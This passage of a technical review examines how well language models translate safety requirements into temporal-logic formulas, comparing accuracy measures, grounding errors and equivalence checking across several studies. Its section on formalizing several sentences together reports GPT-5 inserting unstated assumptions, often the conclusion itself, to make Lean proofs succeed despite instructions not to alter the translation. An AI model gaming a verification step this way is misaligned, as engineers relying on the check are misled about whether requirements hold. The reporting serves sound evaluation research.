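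English and colleagues gave each translator two scores. The structure score counts formulas that are logically equivalent to the reference when placeholders stand for the propositions. The grounded score also requires every proposition to refer to the right thing.

| Domain | NL2TL: structure / grounded | Lang2LTL: structure / grounded | GinSign: structure / grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 98.7% / 60.1% | 100% / 73.6% | 100% / 98.3% |
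| Search and rescue | 95.0% / 54.4% | 100% / 59.0% | 100% / 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 99.0% / 46.2% | 100% / 38.8% | 100% / 95.0% |

The two earlier translators scored almost perfectly on structure, but more than half of their formulas in the warehouse were wrong. A third translator, NL2LTL with GPT-4.1, scored only about 42% even on structure. Lang2LTL picks the name whose numerical vector is closest to that of the phrase. This works poorly in the warehouse, where the sentences describe objects in unusual words, such as "glass for alcoholic beverage" for `wine_glass`.

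Errors also compound within a sentence. For single propositions, Lang2LTL scored 86.2%, 77.6% and 61.8% in the three domains. Squaring these scores gives about 74%, 60% and 38%, very close to its grounded scores for whole formulas. We would expect this if a typical sentence had two propositions and the model got each right or wrong independently.

GinSign's scores depend partly on familiar names, because its model had trained on the names in the test. When English and colleagues withheld some warehouse constants from training, the model still matched them correctly 94% of the time. But its F1 score, which reflects both missed and mistaken matches, was only 67%. This suggests that it did badly on some of the rarer names. A new project would have many unfamiliar names. The test also contained no numerical thresholds or time limits, and the general-purpose models in the comparison were no newer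 than GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4o did best of these on warehouse constants, with an F1 score of 70%.

### Where the errors enter

The sentences come from VLTL-Bench, the test set that *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* introduced. VLTL-Bench gives the correct answer for each step, so researchers can test one step without errors carried over from earlier steps. It also has one trace that satisfies each requirement and one that violates it. The table gives the range of results across the three domains.

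| Step | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Overlap between the phrases the model marked and the correct ones | 93–97% (GPT-4.1 mini) |
| Translation | Correct formulas from correctly lifted sentences | 100% (NL2TL) |
| Grounding | Correct single propositions | 14–82% (three GPT models) |
| Grounding | Sentences with every proposition correct | 5–69% (three GPT models) |
| Trace checking | Formulas with the right verdict on both traces | 46–61% (NL2TL with GPT grounding) |

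Most of the loss occurs at grounding. Giving the models the system's full list of names did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 mini rose from 24% to 34% of propositions correct in the warehouse but fell from 67% to 28% on traffic lights. The prompt with the list also had three worked examples instead of nine, so the list may not have caused the drop.

The paper reports 26–60% end-to-end accuracy, from sentence to finished formula, for three translators. These figures are probably too high. NL2TL scored 46.2% on warehouse sentences, yet no model got every proposition right in more than 13% of them. Eight of the nine end-to-end figures are identical to results from the trace test, so they probably measure how often a formula correctly classified two traces.

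A wrong formula can pass that test. In one warehouse requirement, the robot must always be delivering a bench, idling or searching for a wine glass. If a model links "wine glass" to `cup`, the formula still gives the right verdict on a trace where the robot always idles and on one where it does none of the three. The grounded scores for NL2TL in the GinSign comparison are the same end-to-end figures, so they are probably too high as well.

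The sentences also come from only 43 templates, and the models are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how current models perform on real requirements, but the test shows that a model can score perfectly on structure even when its grounding is very poor.

### Several sentences together

A model that formalizes several sentences together can add a statement that none of them contains (fabrication), leave a sentence out (omission), or produce formulas that cannot all be true at once (contradiction). *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) added these three categories to an existing list of errors in single sentences, such as reversed implications and wrong names.

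Contradictions are especially harmful because anything follows from them. Suppose an engineer assumes that the main pump always runs and the backup pump is always off, and a language model translates these assumptions for a model checker. If the language model uses `pump_on` for both pumps, the assumptions become G `pump_on` and G ¬`pump_on`. No trace satisfies both, so the checker has no runs to examine and every requirement passes.

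Kim and colleagues studied logical reasoning, not safety requirements. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, 303 problems, each with premises and a conclusion. The models had to translate each problem into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and then prove or disprove the conclusion. When a model did both steps in one pass, Lean accepted 87–99% of the outputs, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. In 124 cases the proof was valid but the answer was wrong. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified 29 of these as involving an unfaithful translation, most often because the translating model had added common knowledge that was not in the premises.

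The results changed when the models translated the problem first and wrote the proof in a separate step, with instructions not to alter the translation. GPT-5 added a new assumption during the proof in 107 of 909 runs, and tended to do so after failed attempts at a proof. In 59 of the 105 additions that Kim and colleagues analysed, it assumed the conclusion, and in 12 it introduced a contradiction. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation in the second step, but it made errors in the translation itself.

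In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that connects Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an assumption, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Comparing the two steps reveals GPT-5's added assumption but not DeepSeek-R1's mistake, which was in the translation from the start.

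A model that only translates requirements has no proof to complete, so it has less reason to invent assumptions. The findings are more relevant to systems in which the same model also tries to make the verification succeed. Contradictions can also come from the source text. In seven of the problems, the English premises contradicted one another, and a faithful translation would preserve those contradictions.

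### Why a parser cannot detect these errors

A parser accepts both `altitude` > 10000 and `altitude` > 3048, and it also accepts a formula that lacks a condition. It has no access to the English sentence or the system's documentation, so it can't check the formula against them. Checking names against the project's list of signals would catch an invented signal, but not a real signal used in the wrong place.

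Quansah and Bonnah measured how many wrong formulas such checks miss. Of the outputs from their translator, which is based on a 3-billion-parameter model, 93.7% were legal formulas but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. Parsing caught 8.7% of the wrong outputs. Two further checks, for formulas that no trace satisfies and formulas that every trace satisfies, caught another 19.7%. The remaining 71.6% passed all three checks, and the paper's overall pass rates imply a higher share, about 81%.

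Of 100 errors that passed, 17 involved wrong, missing or invented propositions, and 9 were grounding failures. Most of the others involved scope and temporal operators. Of the nine formulas in the table at the start of this section, only G(`valve_open` → `valve_open`) would fail any of these checks, because it is true of every trace.

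## Telling a harmless difference from a changed meaning

Two formulas that look quite different can allow the same traces, and a one-symbol difference can change the required behaviour. An output is *equivalent* to its reference formula if both allow exactly the same traces. If not, the output may be too weak, too strong, or *incomparable* with the reference, meaning that each formula allows some trace the other forbids.

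The table classifies six possible translations of "Whenever the pressure is high, the valve shall be open at the next step". The reference formula is G(p → X v). The letters A to F are only labels, so output F is unrelated to the operator F.

| Output | Formula | Relation to the reference | Trace only the reference allows | Trace only the output allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ¬F(p ∧ ¬X v) | Equivalent | none | none |
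| B | G(p → F v) | Too weak | none | p, –, v |
| C | G(p → (v ∧ X v)) | Too strong | p, v | none |
| D | G(X v → p) | Incomparable | –, v | p, – |
| E | p → X v | Too weak | none | –, p, – |
| F | G(p ∧ X v) | Too strong | – | none |

Output A rules out any state in which the pressure is high and the valve is not open one step later. This is the reference rule stated in negative form, so both allow exactly the same traces. Output B differs from the reference by a single operator, but it allows the valve to open an hour late. It also allows a valve that is open when the pressure rises to shut one step later, because "eventually" includes the present state.

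The labels give the direction of a difference but not its size. Outputs C and F are both too strong, but C rejects only controllers that wait for the pressure to rise before opening the valve, while F rejects every system whose pressure is ever normal.

A program can check how the reference formula and the model's output relate by running two searches, one for a trace that satisfies the reference and violates the output, and one for the reverse. If neither search finds a trace, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the program can show a trace it found to the engineer, who can judge it without reading either formula.

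### Guarantees and assumptions

Whether it is safer for a formula to be too weak or too strong depends on its use. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), a paper from Amazon Web Services, distinguishes two uses. A formula can state a *guarantee*, which engineers check a system against, or an *assumption*, which they rely on without checking because someone else is responsible for it. A guarantee must be at least as strong as the intended meaning, and an assumption must be no stronger than it.

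Suppose one team builds the valve controller and another designs the tank. If the first team checks its controller against output C, any controller that passes also meets the real requirement. The team may reject some good designs, but it won't accept a bad one. If the tank designers rely on output C, however, they assume the valve is already open when the pressure rises. The real requirement doesn't guarantee that, and the tank may fail during the extra step. Output B is a poor check on the controller, but the tank designers can safely rely on it, since any controller that meets the real requirement also satisfies output B.

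A formula that no trace satisfies is the extreme case. It is useless but harmless as a guarantee, because it rejects every trace. If it is used as an assumption, every proof succeeds.

A specification that is too strong is therefore not necessarily safe, and an engineer needs some other reason to call a difference harmless. A difference is harmless if it changes no verdict that matters for the system. Equivalence to the reference is the best evidence of this. People also excuse an output because it expresses another reading that the sentence allows, or because it disagrees with the reference only on traces the system cannot produce.

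### Another admissible reading

An admissible reading is a meaning that a competent engineer could fairly give an ambiguous sentence. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) give the example "every request is followed by a grant" in *LTLGUARD*. The grant could come in the same step, G(r → g), in the next step, G(r → X g), or at any later step, G(r → X F g). No two of these formulas are equivalent. The valve requirement specifies the next step, so output B is an error rather than an admissible reading.

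LTLGuard translates sentences into formulas using small open models that an organisation can run on its own computers. It shows the model similar sentences from a stored collection, along with their formulas, restricts the output to legal syntax, and checks sets of formulas for conflicts. Andresel and colleagues list three sentences for which LTLGuard's formula differed from the expected one, and they attribute the differences to ambiguity. In the table below, p and q stand for any two conditions.

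| Sentence | Stronger formula | LTLGuard's output | Trace only the output allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system shall eventually reach a safe state. | GF `safe` | F `safe` | `safe`, – |
| p and q should not be both true. | G ¬(p ∧ q) | ¬(p ∧ q) | –, pq |
| After p, always q. | G(p → G q) | G(p → X G q) | p, q |

The output is the weaker formula in all three cases, but they should be judged differently. F `safe` is what the first sentence literally requires, and it may be enough for a shutdown procedure that runs once. It is not enough for a controller that can run into trouble repeatedly, because the formula requires nothing more after one visit to the safe state. The stronger formula requires the system to keep returning to safety, but also allows it to keep leaving. An engineer who wants the system to reach safety and stay there needs a third formula, FG `safe`.

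The second sentence is not really ambiguous. The formula ¬(p ∧ q) constrains only the first state of a run, so it forbids the two signals from clashing at start-up but allows them to clash afterwards. No competent engineer would mean that. The translation has again left out "always", which should count as an ordinary mistake rather than a different reading of the sentence.

In the third sentence, the output may be the better translation, since "after p" suggests that q starts one step later. But that delay can matter. If p means that a machine's guard is open and q means that its blade has stopped, the output allows the blade to be turning in the first state where the guard is open.

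Andresel and colleagues also measured how much a score depends on accepting other readings. They tested LTLGuard with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, on 36 difficult sentences from an earlier tool. Strict scoring counted only the meaning chosen by the expert who wrote the reference as correct, while lenient scoring also allowed plausible alternatives.

| Stored examples | Strict | Lenient |
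|---|---|---|
| Including some with the same sentence patterns as the test | 75.0% (27 of 36) | 77.8% (28 of 36) |
| Without those | 50.0% (18 of 36) | 63.9% (23 of 36) |

Without the matching examples, five formulas failed the strict test but passed the lenient one. Andresel and colleagues conclude that strict scoring may underestimate how useful a translator is. That is fair, but they decided themselves which formulas counted as "plausible", and their second sentence above suggests they judged generously.

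The matching examples also nearly closed the gap between the two scores, and one sentence shows how. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" can mean that c must follow when either condition fails, or only when both do. If a and b stand for two working cooling pumps and c for an alarm, only the first reading requires the alarm when a single pump fails. LTLGuard produced the "either" reading, as the expert did, when its collection contained a near-duplicate of the sentence, and the "both" reading when it didn't. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula stored with the near-duplicate, the output changed accordingly. A project can therefore set its own conventions through the examples it supplies. But a model's reading may then depend on which examples it was given, so it shouldn't be treated as evidence of what the sentence means.

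A small rewording can sometimes show that what looks like a different interpretation is just inconsistency. Andresel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B six sentences of the same form, such as "Every request is eventually granted" and "Every message is eventually delivered". Without LTLGuard's aids, the model translated three correctly as G(p → F q) and the other three as GF q. The second formula is too strong, because it requires deliveries to keep happening forever even if nobody sends a message. Someone who read "every … is eventually …" that way would do so in all six.

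Evaluators who list the admissible readings before looking at any output can't later excuse a wrong formula as an unusual interpretation. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) did this for five sentences, which had 14 readings in total. ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, of which 11 matched a listed reading. The other three matched none, mostly because they attached a condition about avoiding something to the wrong point in time. For one sentence with two readings, ChatGPT produced neither. According to the paper, another prompt might have produced different results.

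### When an admissible reading is still the wrong one

Even a reasonable reading of a requirement can change what a machine does. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, and used a solver to compare the translations. For 12 requirements, the translations were not all equivalent. The formulas describe single states rather than whole traces, but the comparison works the same way.

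Under one of these requirements, the blood pump "cannot be started anymore" once someone has confirmed that the dialyser, the filter that cleans the blood, is empty. Read literally, this forbids starting the pump but allows a pump that is already running to continue. The clarified version also forbids keeping it running. A translator that chose the literal reading would have made no linguistic mistake, but if the designers meant the pump to stop, the resulting formula would allow behaviour they wanted to forbid.

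Two readings can also be reasonable individually but cause an error when combined. One requirement sets an air-detection limit of 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next sets 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". It is unclear whether each range includes 200. If a model includes it in both, the limit at exactly 200 mL/min must be both 0.2 and 0.3 mL, which is a contradiction. If the model excludes it from both, there is no limit at that flow. The case is plausible, since one of the study's own test questions uses a target blood flow of 200 mL/min.

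Hall and Eiers had the model rewrite each of the 12 requirements until five new translations agreed. For the air limits, it assigned 200 to the lower range, which gives the stricter limit. A less successful rewrite removed one of the two permitted ways of dosing an anticoagulant. The original requirement has a pump deliver the drug "at the set rate or set volume", but the new version says "at exactly the set rate". The translations then agreed, which showed that the new sentence was clear but not that it kept the original meaning. The system passes its rewrites to the user for review, which is needed to catch changes like this.

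The choice between readings usually depends on facts outside the sentence. Acar and Goldweber illustrate this with "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". One candidate formula requires an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity. Two stronger candidates add either a signed authorisation token or a list of approved network addresses. If the service must follow a card-industry standard that requires proof of payment authorisation, only the candidate with the token fits. If the service only needs two independent layers of protection, either stronger candidate is sufficient, but the sentence doesn't require either one in particular. The engineer can then ask the client whether some other second layer would also be acceptable.

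### Traces the system cannot produce

The surroundings of a requirement can also make two different formulas agree. Take the invented condition from the previous section:

G((`pressure_high` ∧ `auto_mode`) → X `valve_open`)

This formula is too weak if the machine has a manual mode. If it has none, `auto_mode` is always true, and the formula has the same truth value as the reference on every trace the machine can produce, so the difference is harmless. If a later version adds a manual mode, the unchanged formula becomes too weak.

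Engineers can easily misjudge what a system cannot do. A broken machine may produce a trace that a working one never would, and many safety requirements exist for broken machines. Engineers can also rule out a trace by assuming what they should be checking, as an example from the dialysis study shows.

One requirement there is that the software must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the return line falls below a lower limit. Another is that this pressure must always stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If we assume the machine meets the second requirement, the pressure never reaches the limit and the alarm rule never applies. Any formula with the same trigger is then equivalent to the correct one, even a formula that keeps the pump running and silences the alarm. The assumption rules out the very cases the alarm is meant for, when the pressure does fall too low.

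Hall and Eiers treat the overlap as a reason for an engineer to look again, not as proof that the alarm rule is unnecessary. When they compare two versions of a requirement, they assume only background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative. In one test they altered each of the 64 requirements in turn, and the comparison detected 63 of the changes. If they had also assumed the other 63 requirements each time, the comparison could not have detected any change to the response in the alarm rule.

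An assumption about the system can also make a useless formula look adequate. Suppose the payment service in Acar and Goldweber's example runs on an open network where no address list covers all legitimate traffic. The candidate with the address list then conflicts with the facts, so no possible configuration satisfies it. It passes the test for being strong enough only because no possible configuration could make it fail. Acar and Goldweber's method discards such candidates. Anyone who compares formulas only on possible traces should likewise check that each formula allows at least one of them.

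### Changed wording and changed meaning in an early study

Bertram, Boß and colleagues tried to grade wording and meaning separately in *Technical Report on Neural Language Models and Few-Shot Learning* (2022). They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to rewrite car requirements from Daimler. The output was structured English with keywords such as IF, THEN, MUST and LESS, not yet a logical formula. Five software engineers graded each result independently, then discussed their grades and took a majority vote. The counts below are for prompts with six worked examples.

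| Class | Wording | Meaning | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | 14 |
| 2 | One or two slips | Correct | 3 |
| 3 | Correct | Incomplete | 3 |
| 4 | One or two slips | Incomplete | 0 |
| 5 | Serious faults, or the keyword rule not applied | Not graded separately | 4 |
| 6 | Not graded separately | Wrong | 3 |

On this scale, 14 of 27 sentences (52%) were fully correct, and 17 (63%) had the right meaning with at most small slips in wording. Separating slips from faults in meaning is useful because a syntax checker could find many of the slips, but a person has to find the faults in meaning.

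The scale does not record whether an error makes a requirement too weak or too strong, however. Given one example, GPT-J changed a light intensity "lower than 400cd" to LESS OR EQUAL 400cd, which is too weak because it allows exactly 400. It changed a vehicle weight of "no more than 3.5t" to LESS THAN 3.5t, which is too strong because it forbids exactly 3.5. Both errors affect only a single value, and both went into class 3. So did a much broader error, in which a rule about cornering lights lost the note "only armored vehicles" and so applied to every car.

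The notation could also change a requirement's meaning. Bertram and colleagues wanted every requirement to contain MUST, so a daytime running light that "can" be dimmed while the indicator flashes became one that MUST be dimmed. If "can" was meant only to permit dimming, a car that never dims the light would satisfy the old requirement but violate the new one. The scale still counts such a rewrite as correct because it follows the rule.

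Some of GPT-J's mistakes probably came from its examples. One example paired "below" with LESS OR EQUAL, the same error GPT-J made with the light intensity. Another paired a deviation that "must not exceed 0.05s" with GREATER OR EQUAL 0.05s, which is backwards. Bertram and colleagues attributed GPT-J's frequent confusion of "less" with "greater" to a lack of understanding, but the reversed example may have contributed.

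### Three scores from one landing-gear test

The 2025 GE Aerospace study used a simpler scale. Meng and colleagues gave each of their 19 landing-gear formulas 2 points if it was perfect, 1 if it had a single error in a term, an operator or the order of operations, and 0 if it was not close. The translator used Mistral 7B. Before the test, someone familiar with temporal logic had reworded the requirements to remove ambiguity and name each door.

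| Score | Formulas | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 26 of 38 |

This table gives three ways to report the translator's accuracy. It was perfect on 47% of the requirements, earned 68% of the available points, and was at least nearly right 89% of the time. The 89% is misleading because the differences it counts as "nearly right" were not harmless. All eight formulas with 1 point had timing errors, in requirements with the phrase "more than N seconds". The two formulas with 0 points also involved durations.

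The requirements come from *Landing gear system*, a public case study by Boniol and Wiels that divides them into rules for normal operation and rules for failures. Exactly eight requirements contain "more than" a number of seconds, and two others concern a 15-second wait. These ten are all of the failure rules, which determine when the system must report a fault. So by the study's own scoring, the translator got every rule for normal operation right and none of the failure rules.

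### The seven-second rule

One of the formulas with 1 point can be checked in detail, because Meng and colleagues print it. The requirement is that if a door is still locked shut more than seven seconds after the opening valve comes on, the system must set its "normal mode" signal to false. Let s mean that the opening valve is on, c that at least one door is locked shut, and n that normal mode is true. With X⁶ for six X operators in a row, the output was

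G(((s R ¬c) ∧ X c ∧ X² c ∧ … ∧ X⁶ c ∧ X⁸ c) → ¬n)

Second 7 is missing, so the rule also fires if a door is unlocked at that second and locked again at second 8. By itself, this omission makes the rule fire too often, so the formula is too strong.

A real landing gear may never produce this trace. In the case study, a healthy door unlocks within a few seconds and every failure is permanent, so a door still locked at second 6 will be locked at second 7. A single faulty reading would not produce the trace either, because each sensor has three channels and the software discards one that disagrees with the other two. Under these assumptions, the missing second is harmless. An actual door could stick, come loose and lock again, but the formula would then cause a false alarm rather than a missed fault.

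The formula has two worse problems, which Meng and colleagues don't mention. The first is in s R ¬c, where the operator R ("release") requires ¬c to be true up to and including the first state in which s is true. So the rule applies only if no door is locked shut when the opening valve comes on. But a normal landing or take-off sequence starts with all the doors locked shut. If one of them jams and never opens, the left side of the implication is false and the formula requires nothing. The formula is therefore satisfied by a trace on which the valve is on, the door stays locked and normal mode stays true forever, although this is the fault that the requirement describes.

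The other problem is that ¬n has no X in front of it, so it applies at second 0. When the rule does fire, it demands the fault signal at the moment the valve comes on, eight seconds before the system can know that anything is wrong. A controller that correctly reports the fault at second 8 would violate it. The formula is thus incomparable with the requirement. A better translation would be

G((s ∧ c ∧ X c ∧ … ∧ X⁸ c) → X⁸ ¬n)

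The model made the miscount itself but copied the other two problems from the worked example in the prompt, which concerned three seconds instead of seven. A current model would very likely count to eight, but it might copy the example just as closely. The other seven formulas with 1 point probably share these faults, since they came from the same prompt and the same kind of sentence.

### A translation scored as perfect

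Meng and colleagues also print one of the nine formulas that scored 2. The requirement is that in normal mode, the valves that extend or retract the gear may be on only when all three doors are open. Let e mean that one of these valves is on, d that all three doors are open, and n again that normal mode is true. The output treats the two valves in separate clauses, but combining them does not change its meaning:

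- Output: G(¬e U (n ∧ d))
- Direct translation of the requirement: G((n ∧ e) → d)

The two are not equivalent, as the definition of "until" shows. Because of the G, the until-clause must hold from every state onwards. "Until" requires its right side to become true at some point, so from every state there must be a later moment, or the present one, with normal mode on and the doors open. In any state where a gear valve is on, ¬e is false, so n ∧ d must be true in that same state. The output is therefore equivalent to

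GF(n ∧ d) ∧ G(e → (n ∧ d))

This implies the direct translation but adds two demands that are not in the requirement: the doors must be open in normal mode again and again, forever, and the gear valves must never be on outside normal mode.

Both extra conditions matter on traces that the landing gear can easily produce. According to Boniol and Wiels, the doors close at the end of both extension and retraction. Once the pilot stops moving the handle, the doors stay shut and the run violates the formula. An aircraft that is parked or cruising with its doors properly closed would therefore count as faulty.

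The ban on using the valves outside normal mode could affect a real emergency. Another requirement sets normal mode to false if a gear is still locked up more than seven seconds after its extension valve came on. The normal control sequence keeps that valve on until the gear is down. A controller that reports the fault and keeps trying to lower the gear would violate the formula, although the original requirement allows it. Replacing U with the weak until would remove the demand that the doors keep opening, but it would not remove the ban on using the valves.

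The output still earned its 2 points under the test's rules because it was identical to the reference formula that Meng and colleagues had written by hand. An equivalence check would have confirmed that score and rejected the direct translation. Equivalent formulas are satisfied by exactly the same traces, so if the reference is wrong, any output equivalent to it is wrong too. Newcomb and Ochoa reduced this risk by judging each output against the sentence itself.

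## What the common accuracy measures count

Most studies of these translators report accuracy as a single figure, the percentage of requirements whose output passes some test. The test differs from study to study, so the percentages don't all measure the same thing.

| Measure | When an output counts as correct |
|---|---|
| Syntactic validity | A parser accepts it. |
| Exact match | Its text is the same as the reference formula's, apart from spacing and the spelling of operators. |
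| Structure-only match | Its operators are arranged as in the reference. Signal names and numbers are ignored. |
| Logical equivalence | It is true of exactly the same traces as the reference. |
| One-way entailment | It follows from the reference, or the reference follows from it. |
| Language-model judge | Another model decides that the meaning is right. |

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, write the equivalence version as

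success rate = (1/N) Σ 1(φ̂ᵢ ≡ φᵢ)

where φ̂ᵢ is the model's formula for requirement i, φᵢ is the reference, and 1(…) is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. Replacing "≡" with another test gives the other rows of the table.

Text-overlap measures give each output a percentage rather than marking it right or wrong. *Edit similarity* is 1 − d/L, where d is the smallest number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the reference formula, and L is the length of the longer formula. *Jaccard similarity* is the number of distinct symbols that appear in both formulas, divided by the number that appear in either.

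The next table applies these measures to outputs A to F from the previous section. The reference is again G(p → X v), which means "whenever the pressure is high, the valve shall be open at the next step". Edit similarity counts brackets as symbols, but Jaccard similarity leaves them out.

| Measure | A: ¬F(p ∧ ¬X v) | B: G(p → F v) | C: G(p → (v ∧ X v)) | D: G(X v → p) | E: p → X v | F: G(p ∧ X v) |
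|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relation to the reference | equivalent | too weak | too strong | incomparable | too weak | too strong |
| Syntactic validity | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Exact match | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Edit similarity | 56% | 86% | 64% | 43% | 57% | 86% |
| Jaccard similarity | 38% | 67% | 83% | 100% | 80% | 67% |
| Structure-only match | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
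| Logical equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Reference implies output | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Output implies reference | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Language-model judge | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies | varies |

Of the fixed tests, only logical equivalence accepts A and rejects the other five. Exact match rejects A because it is written differently from the reference. Text overlap is worse, because it ranks harmful outputs above the harmless one. D reverses the implication but contains the same symbols as the reference, so its Jaccard similarity is 100%, while A scores lowest of the six. Edit similarity puts B and F at the top, although B lets the valve open an hour late and F rejects any system whose pressure is ever normal.

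Partial credit can have the same effect. *ReasonSTL* trains its translator with a reward that compares two formulas from the outermost operator inwards and gives no credit for a mismatched operator or anything inside it. A would score zero because it begins with ¬ instead of G, while B would get credit for G, the implication and p. The landing-gear scale gave one point out of two for a formula with a single wrong operator, so B would get half marks there too.

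Structure-only match agrees with exact match here because none of the six outputs has a wrong signal or number. It would accept such errors, including G(v → X p), which requires high pressure after the valve opens, and an alarm set at 80% oxygen instead of 90%. The structure score in the GinSign comparison was more lenient towards A because it accepted equivalent structures. It also ignored names, and scores near 100% fell by more than half in the warehouse when names were included.

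One-way entailment is informative only if the study reports which direction it checks. Checking that the reference entails the output accepts any formula at least as weak as the reference, including B, E and a formula that is true of every trace. Checking that the output entails the reference accepts C and F, and would also accept a formula that no trace satisfies. For a formula used as a guarantee, only the second check is safe, because any system that satisfies an accepted formula also satisfies the reference.

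### Several attempts at the same requirement

Some studies let the model try several times and count a requirement as solved if any attempt is right. If c of n attempts are correct, the chance that a random selection of k of them contains at least one correct formula is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose outputs A to F were six attempts at the valve requirement. Then n is 6 and c is 1, so pass@1 is 17%, pass@3 is 50% and pass@6 is 100%, although five of the six formulas are wrong.

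Pass@k suits programming tasks, where tests can pick out the working program. An engineer with a new requirement has no reference formula to check the candidates against. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT 5.2 rose from 83% on single attempts to 93% with five, but that gain helps only someone who can recognise the right formula among the candidates. For anyone who takes the first output, the relevant score is pass@1, which was 83%.

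### Why validity can rise faster than accuracy

About 86% of the outputs from Quansah and Bonnah's translator passed all three automatic checks described earlier, for illegal syntax, contradictions and formulas that are true of every trace. Fewer than a third of the outputs that passed were equivalent to the reference.

The translator includes a program that repairs malformed outputs, which improved validity more than equivalence. Repair raised the share of valid outputs from 83.2% to 93.7%, but the share of equivalent ones only from 24.1% to 27.8%. Of the outputs that needed repair, 18.4% ended up equivalent, compared with 29.1% of those that did not.

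Validity was more useful as a training signal. Quansah and Bonnah rewarded the model for formulas that parsed and were neither contradictory nor true of every trace. Without this stage of training, validity fell by only 4.3 points, but equivalence fell by 9.6 points, to 18.2%. Rewarding these properties evidently also helped the model get the meaning right.

Letting a model revise its output until a checker accepts it has a different effect. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured this for mathematical statements from university textbooks, which models translated into the language of the proof checker Lean. A statement "compiles" if Lean accepts it as well formed. This is a stricter test than parsing a temporal formula, because Lean also checks that every expression has a suitable type. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each compiling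 statement meant the same as the original. The table shows GPT-5.2's translations, so one of the two judges was grading its own work.

| GPT-5.2, 227 statements | Compiled | Accepted by both judges | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| With compiler messages and further attempts | 203 | 127 | 76 |

Compiler feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted statements, but the judges accepted only 63% of the statements that compiled with feedback, compared with 83% of those that compiled at the first attempt. Across the four set-ups with compiler feedback, the accepted share fell from 82.9% for runs of one or two steps to 11.5% for runs of 19 to 24. Part of the drop is probably because harder statements take more steps, but some revisions also changed a statement's meaning to make it compile. Many translators for temporal logic have a similar loop after the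 syntax check.

### How Danso and colleagues tested equivalence

Danso and colleagues used logical equivalence to evaluate a larger set of models and prompts. Their main test had 306 sentences from the *Little Tricky Logic* material and 141 from textbooks and papers on formal logic. Testing equivalence requires both formulas to use the same names for the same things, so each sentence came with a list that linked its phrases to propositions. The model checker NuSMV then tested whether the reference formula implied the output, and vice versa.

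The seven models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. The newest dates from 2025. There were three styles of prompt:

- The *minimal* prompt lists the LTL symbols and asks for a formula.
- The *detailed* prompt adds a grammar and definitions of most operators, though not of "until". It also forbids operators about the past, such as "previously", and then lists them among the permitted symbols.
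- The *Python* prompt defines formulas as Python data structures, with code that evaluates them on a trace, and asks the model to write the one line that builds the formula.

Within each style, the model saw either no examples or three, or it saw none and revised its own answer once.

On average, 24.4% of outputs were equivalent to the reference. The reference implied the output in 34.5% of cases, and the output implied the reference in 31.5%. Equivalent outputs are in both of these figures, so subtracting them leaves the outputs that were strictly too weak or too strong. Only about 49% of outputs parsed. If the averages count the rest as failures, the outputs divide roughly as follows:

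| Outcome | Share of all outputs | Share of outputs that parsed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 24% | 49% |
| Too weak | 10% | 20% |
| Too strong | 7% | 15% |
| Incomparable | 8% | 16% |
| Did not parse | 51% | – |

An output that the reference implies is either as strong as the reference or weaker. Under Danso and colleagues' own definitions, the difference between 34.5% and 31.5% therefore means that the models wrote somewhat more formulas that were too weak, although the paper interprets it as "a tendency toward over-specification". A model checker is less likely to expose formulas that are too weak than ones that are too strong.

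Only 18.7% of outputs had exactly the same structure as the reference formula, so at least 5.7 of the 24.4 points came from formulas that were equivalent but built differently. For "No more than one thread can have the lock", for instance, a model listed all the permitted combinations instead of writing ¬(x₁ ∧ x₂). A structural comparison would reject that answer even though it is equivalent.

### What happened to the unparsed outputs

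Danso and colleagues write that their accuracy figures exclude outputs that NuSMV could not compare because of malformed syntax or mismatched names. Their detailed counts suggest that they excluded these outputs for some models but not for others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the Python prompt and three examples, produced 269 equivalent formulas, 145 that were not equivalent and 456 that could not be compared. The equivalent formulas make up 65% of the comparable outputs and 31% of all outputs, and the reported accuracy is 33%. When the counts for all models and prompts are pooled, 47% of comparable outputs were equivalent, or 30% of all outputs.

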